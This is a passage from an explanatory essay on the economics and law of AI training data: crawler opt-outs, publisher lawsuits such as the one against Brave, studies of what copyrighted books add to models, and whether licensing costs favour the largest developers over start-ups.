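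Sag's point that each work is worth nearly nothing holds for a single novel offered to a developer that already has a million others, but the million together may be worth a great deal. Authors who negotiate as a group could therefore ask for much more than the near-zero price each would get alone, so the antitrust exemption that the White House floated in March 2026 could matter to publishers.

### How much of the web is closed to crawlers

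Publishers can also restrict supply by telling crawlers not to access their sites. Estimates of the share that do so range from under 1% to 60%, mostly because researchers have looked at different sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) collects earlier counts by Fletcher and by Longpre and colleagues, and adds a crawl of 3.4 million sites in five EU countries. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the million most popular sites.

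| Sites | Date | Share that blocks or opts out | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries | End of 2023 | 48% (OpenAI's crawlers) | Fletcher |
| 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training datasets | 2024 | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Random domains from the same datasets | 2024 | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| One million most popular sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% (OpenAI's training crawler) | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
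| Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.8% | Lawenda |
| German sites | October 2026 | 0.7% | Lawenda |

The sites with the most text are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers, so a count of websites understates the loss of data. Reputable news sites also block crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2025, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. They did not test whether this makes models less accurate.

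Site owners object to training more than to retrieval. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of popular sites blocked the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data, while 6.5% blocked the one that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks for it. Owners may be more willing to allow retrieval because they hope a retrieved page will bring them a visitor.

Web platforms and hosting companies often write their customers' robots.txt files, and Lawenda found that their default settings largely determine whether a site opts out of AI training. Where a platform opts its customers out by default, between 60% and 95% of their sites carry the opt-out. Where owners have to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% do. In the Czech Republic, such defaults produced 78% of all opt-outs. British ministers dropped their proposed exception partly because nobody could predict how many rightsholders would opt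 out. These figures suggest that ministers could have largely determined that number by choosing the default.

His figures are probably a little low. He took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much AI training data. Sites that block its crawler do not appear on those lists. When he checked against a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, his list had missed about a third of the opt-outs.

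A block also has no effect on copies that developers made before the owner set it, and a crawler can ignore it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, some types of bot obeyed blocks more often than others. Fagan (2026) worries more about new writing. As chatbot summaries keep readers away from websites, publishers lose income and put up paywalls, so good text becomes scarcer as AI depends on it more.

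### Paid crawling and the suit against Brave

Publishers that can block AI crawlers can charge them for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that quotes AI crawlers a price instead of serving them the page. People Inc blocks every bot that is not on its approved list, and Roberts calls this blocking the backbone of a licensing market. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers and said it would divide the money according to how often its browser and search tools used their work.

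These arrangements fail if developers can get the same text another way, so publishers have started suing over access as well as copying. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Reddit had forbidden it. Reddit relied on its terms of use rather than copyright because it does not own its users' posts. *The New York Times* accused Perplexity of taking articles from behind its paywall. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on a licence, and a Perplexity spokesperson replied that facts cannot be copyrighted.

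On 2 November 2026 the *New York Times* and three other American newspapers sued Brave, a San Francisco browser and search company. Like any search engine, Brave copies web pages into an index, but it also sells AI companies access to that index for $5 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). In a test by the *Times*, Brave's service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one article. A developer could apparently get almost the whole article for half a cent without negotiating with the newspaper.

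Three of the newspapers' claims are for copyright infringement, by Brave itself and by the users and AI companies it supplies. Another is about a browser setting that gets around paywalls. American law treats breaking through a technical barrier as a wrong separate from infringement, and the appeal court for New York has declined to recognise fair use as a defence to it. The last claim is for the money Brave made by blocking the papers' advertisements and showing its own.

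Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) reports that the complaints name AI companies including Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI as Brave's customers, but not as defendants. Brave says it does what every search engine does. That is a fair description of building an index, which American courts have long allowed, but search engines usually show a short extract, not 1,291 words out of 1,295.

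The case could affect the price of every retrieval licence. If Brave wins, developers can buy nearly the same text from a search company for much less than from a publisher, and publishers will find it harder to charge for licences. If Brave loses, search companies will have to shorten the text they pass on, or pay for it and raise their prices.

### What protected works add to a model

Developers would pay more for protected works if they knew that models trained without them were much worse. Researchers have tested the effect of leaving these works out in several ways, always at a much smaller scale than that of a frontier model.

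In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google passages from 12,916 books with a character's name removed, and asked for the missing name. The models did better on books in Books3, a dataset of pirated books, and the advantage was larger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews and quotations, but for an obscure one it needs the text. The test measures knowledge of particular books, not whether those books made the models better at translating or answering questions.

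In the same year, Javier de la Rosa and colleagues, including staff of the National Library of Norway, trained Norwegian language models with and without text that publishers control and compared their general ability on a range of tasks. Adding books and newspapers tended to help, but adding fiction seemed to make the models worse. This is a problem for novelists who hope to be paid according to their contribution. Less free text is available in Norwegian than in English, so publishers' work may matter more for Norwegian models.

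Another approach is to leave out unlicensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public domain text from 30 sources. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, and both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size, which Meta had released in 2023.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a comparison of training datasets, reports a less favourable result. At every size tested, models trained on the Common Pile's mixture or on a rival, Common Corpus, scored below those trained on any of the carefully filtered web collections. Another permissively licensed dataset, MixtureVitae, almost matched the web collection FineWeb-Edu on average, but almost entirely because of higher scores on two multiple-choice tests where the FineWeb-Edu model did little better than guessing. On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu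 scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. The study concludes that licence status alone does not predict performance, because the mixture and filtering matter too.

*Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models trained further without Books3, a dataset of books, predicted test passages less accurately than models trained with it. The researchers suggest that professionally written books are better structured and contain less noise. One of the three sets of test passages came from old books, so Books3 may have helped partly because it resembled the test.

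Together, these experiments suggest that protected text helps, but that small models can do respectably without it. They do not show how well a model would write if its developer had never copied the authors' books, which Judge Chhabria thought was the decisive question for market dilution in the Meta case. Standard benchmarks do not measure whether people would want to read a novel written by a model.

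The companies with enough computing power to measure how much books improve AI models have little reason to publish the results. Authors could demand more money if books turned out to matter a great deal, and developers would find it harder to tell governments that AI depends on fair use if books hardly mattered.

### What developers use instead

Developers have also looked for text that carries less legal risk. Anthropic bought and scanned second-hand books, and Judge Alsup distinguished between a library of bought books and a pirated one. This approach is less safe in Europe, where a publisher can reserve its rights with a notice in the book. Penguin Random House began adding a notice against AI training to its books in 2024.

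Developers can use out-of-copyright books from libraries whatever the courts decide about fair use. In 2025 Harvard's library released a dataset of nearly a million scanned volumes, about 242 billion tokens, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. That is under 2% of what Llama 3 was trained on, and most of it is old. *The Big Sleep*, for example, stays in copyright in the United States until 2035. Openly licensed modern text is also scarce. *The German Commons* (2025) presents a collection of 154 billion tokens for German models, and agrees with Sag that getting consent from authors across the whole web is infeasible.

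Companies with many users can train on what those users write. Meta began using the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025, and Anthropic changed its terms that August so that it could train on its customers' chats unless they opted out. Because users give permission by accepting the terms, the legal question becomes one of contract and privacy instead of copyright. But users can license only what they own, so if someone pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot, the newspaper still holds the rights in it.

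The last substitute is synthetic data, which is text that a model generates to train another model. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on such text. A developer can have a model rewrite an article in a way that keeps the facts but changes the wording, which reduces the risk of memorisation, the problem over which OpenAI lost a case in Munich. In the United States, purely machine-written text is not protected by copyright, so the main restriction on using it is contractual. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their output to build competing models.

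Training on synthetic text still carries some legal risk, because the model that generated the text was itself trained on other people's work. If a court held that this first model was an infringing copy, rightsholders would probably argue that the developer could not lawfully use it to produce training data. It would be harder for them to bring a claim against the model trained on the synthetic text, which may never have been trained on their books.

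## Do copyright rules favour the largest developers?

Meta has agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for its journalism, which is a small expense for Meta but more than many AI start-ups earn. Critics of licensing argue that if every developer had to pay for training data, only the largest could afford to build general models. The U.S. Department of Justice used this argument in support of OpenAI, warning of "an oligopoly on LLM training". Some rightsholders and competition campaigners answer that free copying also favours the largest developers, because they have the most computing power and users, and a lot of data that rivals cannot access. Both effects are real, and their size depends on how much developers would have to pay and whether larger developers would pay more.

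### A fixed bill and a royalty

The table compares two hypothetical charges for the data to train a general model. One is a fixed $1.5 billion, the sum Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books, and the other is a royalty of 5% of revenue. Two of the firms are invented. Revenue figures for the others come from Fortune (2026) for OpenAI, and from the research group Epoch AI for Anthropic and the Chinese developer MiniMax.

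| Developer | Revenue | $1.5 billion as a share of revenue | 5% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm (invented) | $30 billion a year | 5% | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 11% | $654 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | 33% | $225 million |
| Start-up (invented) | $100 million a year | 1,500% | $5 million |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | 2,800% | $2.7 million |

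The fixed bill costs the large firm 5% of its revenue and the start-up fifteen times its revenue. Under the royalty, both pay 5% of revenue. Licensing therefore favours the largest developers to the extent that its costs are fixed.

A fixed bill also takes up a smaller share of revenue as a firm grows. Anthropic's settlement equalled a third of its 2025 revenue. Quarterly figures in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* show revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the settlement equalled less than 5% of that.

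In the United States, the range of statutory damages depends on the number of works infringed, not on the infringer's revenue. A start-up that pirated the same books as Anthropic would therefore face the same range of awards. In practice, it would go bankrupt or settle for less, since a rightsholder cannot collect money that the company does not have.

Licence fees are more flexible. News Corp can sell the same archive again at almost no cost, so it has a reason to accept $50,000 from a start-up that cannot pay $50 million. Negotiating costs are harder to reduce. If legal work cost $20,000 per contract, 1,000 contracts would cost $20 million, a fifth of the invented start-up's revenue and less than 0.1% of the large firm's.

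Disclosure rules can also favour the largest developers. A Californian bill, A.B. 412, would make developers list the registered works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works to check against. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, the EFF predicted that the bill would lock in the power of the largest companies.

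### What rivals cannot copy

If every developer may copy the same text for free, the text gives none of them an advantage, and they compete on other things, of which computing power is the most expensive. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

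Having more users also helps a developer, because their conversations show where its chatbot fails, and some developers train on those conversations. A company with a thousand users learns much less this way than one with a hundred million.

Several leading developers also own platforms. Google has YouTube and its search index, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has X. A copyright exception does not give rivals access to this material, because the owner can block crawlers and sue over breaches of its terms of use, as Reddit did with Anthropic. Google can also collect pages from publishers that do not block its search bots because they depend on its search traffic. An exception that lets developers copy whatever they can access therefore benefits the companies with the most access most.

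Even books cost money to turn into data. Copyhype, a blog that takes the rightsholders' side, notes that Anthropic wanted its book-scanning project to produce high-quality text that other companies would not have. Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* gives large firms a further advantage. He allowed the scanning because one digital file replaced each paper book, so twenty start-ups could not safely buy one set of books together and make a digital copy for each company. If buying and scanning a book costs $10, each start-up would have to spend $10 million on a million books.

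The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, told Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. Its brief was one of 56 from outside groups, 29 of them for the plaintiffs and 19 for the defendants (Kang 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The argument works better for competition between chatbots and newspapers than for competition among developers, because a start-up that copies for free may harm a newspaper while also giving OpenAI more competition.

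### Data costs and computing costs

The table compares the cost of data, using a licence at News Corp's price and the $1.5 billion bill, with four developers' spending on research computing. The licence fee covers only the months shown. Research computing includes experiments as well as the final training of a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs.

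| Developer | Research computing | Licence at $50 million a year | Bill of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 1% | 30% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 1% | 37% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | 14% | 820% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | 26% | 1,060% |

One large news licence hardly affects OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would cost a quarter of what MiniMax spent on research computing. EFF put the whole licensing market for training data at $2.5 billion, about 5% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026, so paying for data at these prices would not threaten the leading developers.

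Prices would probably rise if courts required licences, because a developer could no longer refuse to pay and hope to win in court. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) examined 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, and estimated that paying the people who wrote the training data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. This estimate gives an idea of the upper limit on prices.

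Applying that ratio to the $500 million cost of OpenAI's final training runs gives between $5 billion and $500 billion. The lower figure would double OpenAI's research computing bill for 2024, and no company could pay the higher one. Rightsholders would be unlikely to charge that much, since they would earn nothing if nobody paid. The paper favours compensation, but accepts that it would further raise the financial barriers to building a frontier model.

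### Start-ups in court

The size of the leading developers is poor evidence for either side, because both expect these firms to be ahead. Better evidence would be whether small firms can enter the market when data is free, and whether they can get licences when it is not.

Ross Intelligence is the standard example of a start-up closed by a copyright lawsuit. *Copyright Kills Competition*, an EFF article on Techdirt, says that Thomson Reuters' suit eliminated a competitor that might have widened access to the law. Ross shut down about four years before Judge Bibas rejected its fair use defence, so the cost of defending itself was enough to close it. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance that rightsholders had filed more than 100 such lawsuits, most of which depend on fair use.

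Fair use is expensive to rely on because a company learns whether its copying was lawful only after years in court. Large developers can pay for the litigation, but start-ups often cannot. Under Japan's exception, a company knows in advance whether its copying is lawful, so the exception should help small developers more than fair use does, even where an American court would eventually allow the same copying.

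Ross also could not have avoided the lawsuit by paying for a licence, because Thomson Reuters had refused it one. This is the strongest argument that copyright excludes newcomers, and it applies wherever the owner of the data sells a competing product. American courts have sometimes prevented copyright from having this effect. According to Lawfare, they let cable television carry broadcasters' signals and let manufacturers sell video recorders, despite objections from broadcasters and film studios. In those cases the newcomers were copying from established companies. Ross was in a similar position, but OpenAI and Microsoft are not newcomers.

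Record labels sued the music generators Udio and Suno, but both companies stayed in business after agreeing to licences for new models. Licensing can evidently leave room for start-ups, although the terms on which these two compete now depend on the labels.

### Exclusive deals and competition law

Licensing would do more to exclude newcomers if the largest developers bought data on exclusive terms. The economist Christian Peukert (2025) argues that one long contract can lock up an essential dataset. Volume discounts or early access can have much the same effect without an exclusivity clause. Sag warned that OpenAI's deal with News Corp created a "data moat" that smaller developers could not cross. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), of the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, also complain that powerful technology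 firms lock up data this way.

The large news deals have been less exclusive than these warnings suggest. News Corp licensed content to Meta less than two years after it licensed content to OpenAI, and People Inc has licensed content to both Microsoft and Meta. Publishers want several buyers because each one pays. However, almost all the buyers in the largest deals are very large companies, so the deals do not show that a start-up could afford the same content.

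American competition law generally condemns an exclusive contract only if it shuts rivals out of a substantial part of the market. A newspaper group's archive is a tiny part of a dataset as large as Llama 3's, so a single exclusive deal for it would be difficult to challenge. A challenge would be easier if the data had no substitute, as with a database of medical research. The scholar Lim, quoted in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, advises courts to apply antitrust law only where exclusion can be shown, and warns against using it as another way to enforce copyright. Publishers' unhappiness with a price does not necessarily mean that competition has been harmed.

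Exclusive access to new material may matter more than access to an archive. Peukert and his colleagues tested personalised news recommendations and found that their benefit disappeared after a day and a half without fresh data on readers' clicks. Old newspapers do not lose their value for training that fast, but a chatbot without today's news cannot answer questions about it.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

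Developers with much smaller budgets have come fairly close to the leaders. Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, about an eleventh of Anthropic's average rate that year. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities. Its score matched that of the best closed models six or seven months earlier.

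This is the best available evidence for separating the two claims. If the leaders' computing power were enough to keep others out, Z.ai should have fallen further behind, because it spent so much less. A fixed data cost of $1.5 billion would have been eight times what Z.ai spent on research computing in that half-year. For a follower of its size, an expensive licence would probably have been a higher barrier than the leaders' spending on chips.

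The evidence covers only one kind of ability, and Z.ai and MiniMax both depended on investors because they were spending many times their revenue. Epoch AI also explains that followers need less money because leaders use most of their computing to find out what works, and a competitor that learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

A licensing rule might not reach some foreign developers. The Justice Department pointed out that some foreign competitors do not consistently respect American intellectual property. If they ignored the rule, start-ups in California and Paris would pay for licences while Chinese ones would not, unless governments enforced the rule where companies sell their models.

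### What the economic models assume

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an early model by Gans that separates small AI models, whose developers can identify the owners of their data and sign contracts with them, from AI models trained on so much of the web that licensing in advance is infeasible. On this account, a start-up that trains on radiology reports could cope with a licensing rule, but one trying to compete with ChatGPT could not. The Ross case suggests an exception when the owner of the specialist data also competes with the developer.

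*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI firm that sets prices for creators' work before the creators decide how much effort to make. If the firm can take the work for free, creators have little reason to produce good work. Strict copyright does not solve the problem, because the firm is the only buyer. Higher prices would bring it better work but reduce its profit on each unit of quality, so it pays less than would be best for society, even when negotiating costs nothing.

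The economic model predicts that the most original creators lose most. The firm prefers representative data, so it marks down an unusual novel more than one that follows the trend. Over time, a good AI model also leads people to write with its help, which makes their work more alike. When the firm trains on that work, its AI model gets worse, an effect the economists call the "curse of precision".

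Dai and colleagues assumed a dominant buyer, so their model cannot show whether copyright creates one. It does give rightsholders a reason to care about small developers, because if licensing drove those developers out, the remaining buyers could pay less for content. Peukert also predicts this.

### Large developers as champions of small ones

Companies that would benefit from free copying often argue for it by citing the interests of small developers. Meta paid for the Lisbon Council study in which Biga warned that friction in the rules on data mining could permanently lock some firms out. The Justice Department objected to an oligopoly in a brief supporting OpenAI, which would surely be part of any such oligopoly.

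Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, has campaigned for the same result. The American Prospect (2025) reported that its funders include Nvidia and the venture capital firm a16z, that its chief executive is a former Google lobbyist, and that leaked emails show it coordinated with Google. The magazine also reported that the group had asked President Trump to intervene in AI copyright cases, ten months before the Justice Department did so. In August 2026 the group joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in supporting the defendants in a lawsuit over models from MosaicML, a start-up that the software company Databricks had bought. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argued that copyright should prevent infringement, not creative competition.

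The argument can be right even if its funders are biased. EFF sells no AI models and has long defended fair use. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026), it described its brief in the OpenAI case as a defence of the public's rights, including those of researchers and people with disabilities.

Large developers' requests are a better test of their concern for small developers. They have mostly asked for free copying for everyone, which saves them the most money. The AI Progress coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed statutory licensing, although a statutory royalty could be much lower for small firms. The coalition had a respectable reason, since many of the works have no known owner, but it did not ask for an exemption limited to start-ups.

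The largest developers' lobbying against paying for data also suggests that they expect to lose more from it than they would gain from having fewer competitors. If it mainly hurt their rivals, they might quietly welcome it. Small firms could still suffer more than the largest developers would.

### Bans on training with a model's output

OpenAI and Anthropic tell courts that a developer may learn patterns from other people's text without permission, but their terms of service forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. A start-up that collected a million of Claude's answers to train its own chatbot would break its contract with Anthropic, even if copyright protected none of those answers.

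The companies can defend both positions. Their argument about training concerns copyright, which applies without anyone's agreement, whereas customers agree to the terms of service in return for the service. Publishers can use contracts too, as Reddit has tried to do against Anthropic. Training on another model's answers may also come close to copying the product, if the aim is to reproduce its abilities cheaply and sell them to the same customers.

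That last defence is hard to reconcile with the companies' position on fair use. Judge Bibas, and then the Third Circuit, counted it against Ross that it had copied from a product to build a substitute for it. The newspapers say that OpenAI did the same to them. OpenAI answers that a general chatbot is not a substitute for a newspaper, and Judge Stein has to decide whether that is true.

Developers are also in a stronger position than publishers to impose their terms. Customers have to open an account and agree to a developer's terms, whereas a newspaper on the open web can only ask developers to follow its own. Kang reports that when the publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had broken through its technical barriers, the judge dismissed the claim because "robots.txt directives are merely requests". A paywall or login gives a publisher more protection but reduces its readership.

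These bans protect the leaders if followers catch up partly by learning from the leaders' models. Anthropic has named MiniMax among the companies it accuses, according to a post republished on longform.social. The terms are hard to enforce against a company in China, so they probably restrain law-abiding start-ups in America and Europe more than the rivals that worry Anthropic. A government that wanted to help small developers could limit such clauses without taking anything from authors.

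### Collective licensing

The White House has suggested that Congress let rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. Small publishers have the most to gain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* that they have received little licensing revenue from OpenAI and that few can afford to sue. Dai and colleagues found that an intermediary acting for all creators could offset the AI firm's buying power and pay original creators according to what they contribute. They assumed that the intermediary would have full information and act faithfully for its members, and warned that their proposal was not a definitive policy.

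Small developers would benefit only if the intermediary had to offer everyone the same terms. Otherwise, a body that controlled the rights to most published books could charge a price that only developers as large as Meta could afford, or sell to one developer exclusively. Preventing competitors from fixing prices is a main purpose of antitrust law, so immunity for the intermediary ought to come with a duty to license. Large publishers might also prefer to negotiate for themselves, which would leave the intermediary with the works developers want least.

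Some collecting societies already offer AI licences. Peukert lists the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* supports extending licensing to smaller developers and publishers, but warns that licensing costs could become another barrier to entry.

### A statutory licence or a levy

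Peukert proposes a statutory blanket licence for web content, under which larger developers would pay a greater share and a public body would review the rates. Small developers would gain the most, because they would need only one contract and no owner could refuse them as Thomson Reuters refused Ross. Small creators would also receive some money. Peukert is a member of VG WORT and GEMA, which would probably handle some of the payments, and organisations including Google have supported his research.

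Large developers prefer to pay nothing, and rightsholders who can sell exclusive access, or would rather not sell at all, have reason to oppose the plan. When Australian officials considered a compulsory fund, an international coalition of rightsholders called the proposals a broad exception in disguise.

The fee would be hard to design. A royalty on revenue is fair to start-ups, but Google and Meta put AI into services that earn money from advertising, so somebody would have to decide how much of that money to count. A company that gave its model away would owe nothing, even if the model replaced a lot of paid work. Rightsholders would therefore want a minimum fee, which would bring back a fixed cost. A minimum of $1 million would be 1% of the hypothetical start-up's revenue and 0.003% of the large firm's, so a modest minimum would do little damage.

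According to *At the boundary*, an introduction to a set of papers on law and AI, Pamela Samuelson's 2026 study of these schemes found that transaction costs would be prohibitive and that collective licensing would also raise difficult normative and economic problems. A statutory licence removes the cost of negotiating with each owner but not the cost of finding the owners to pay them.

A levy avoids some of this because the payment isn't tied to particular works. *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* describes a proposal by Tylec and colleagues that resembles the EU's private copying levy, under which many countries charge for devices and blank media and pass the money to rightsholders. A government could collect an AI levy on sales within its borders, including sales of models trained abroad, which are hard to reach under copyright law. Customers would pay some of it through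 higher prices. Someone would still have to divide the money among creators without knowing whose work mattered, and collecting societies would tend to pay their own members first.

### Exemptions for small firms and researchers

Governments could instead let small firms train for free and make only large ones pay. If the charge applied to all of a firm's revenue once it passed a threshold, a firm that crossed it by growing from $100 million to $101 million would suddenly owe 5% of the total, or about $5 million. Charging only on revenue above the threshold, as income tax does, would avoid this jump.

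An exemption for small firms could also benefit firms that later become large. Anthropic was a few months old when Ben Mann downloaded millions of pirated books, and five years later it earned $17 billion in a quarter. The exemption might have covered that copying, unless it required lawful access. Rightsholders would object that they were subsidising future large developers. Large developers could also pay a small company to train a model and then buy the company, much as critics accuse them of using nonprofits to assemble datasets.

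Research is a better candidate for an exemption. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* (2026) discusses models trained on scientific papers, where a few large publishers hold most of the rights. Relying wholly on licences could limit such models to a few rich institutions. Academics seldom earn money directly from their articles, so an exemption would cost most authors little. It would cost publishers much more, and they would oppose it. The paper considers an exception that would also allow commercial use. This would make the models more useful outside universities but give large developers the same free access.

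### Public datasets

Public datasets would help small developers without taking revenue from rightsholders. The White House's March 2026 framework asks Congress to fund the release of federal datasets in formats ready for AI training. A government could also release court records, weather data and old library books, already cleaned so that each start-up doesn't have to do it. Few people would oppose this apart from companies that sell cleaned versions of public records.

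Large developers would use the same datasets, so the gap between them and a start-up would shrink only by the money the start-up saved. For the $100 million firm, saving $10 million on scanning and cleaning would be substantial. But public collections contain few recent novels and little current news, and a start-up that needed either would still have to negotiate with the owner or take the legal risk of copying.
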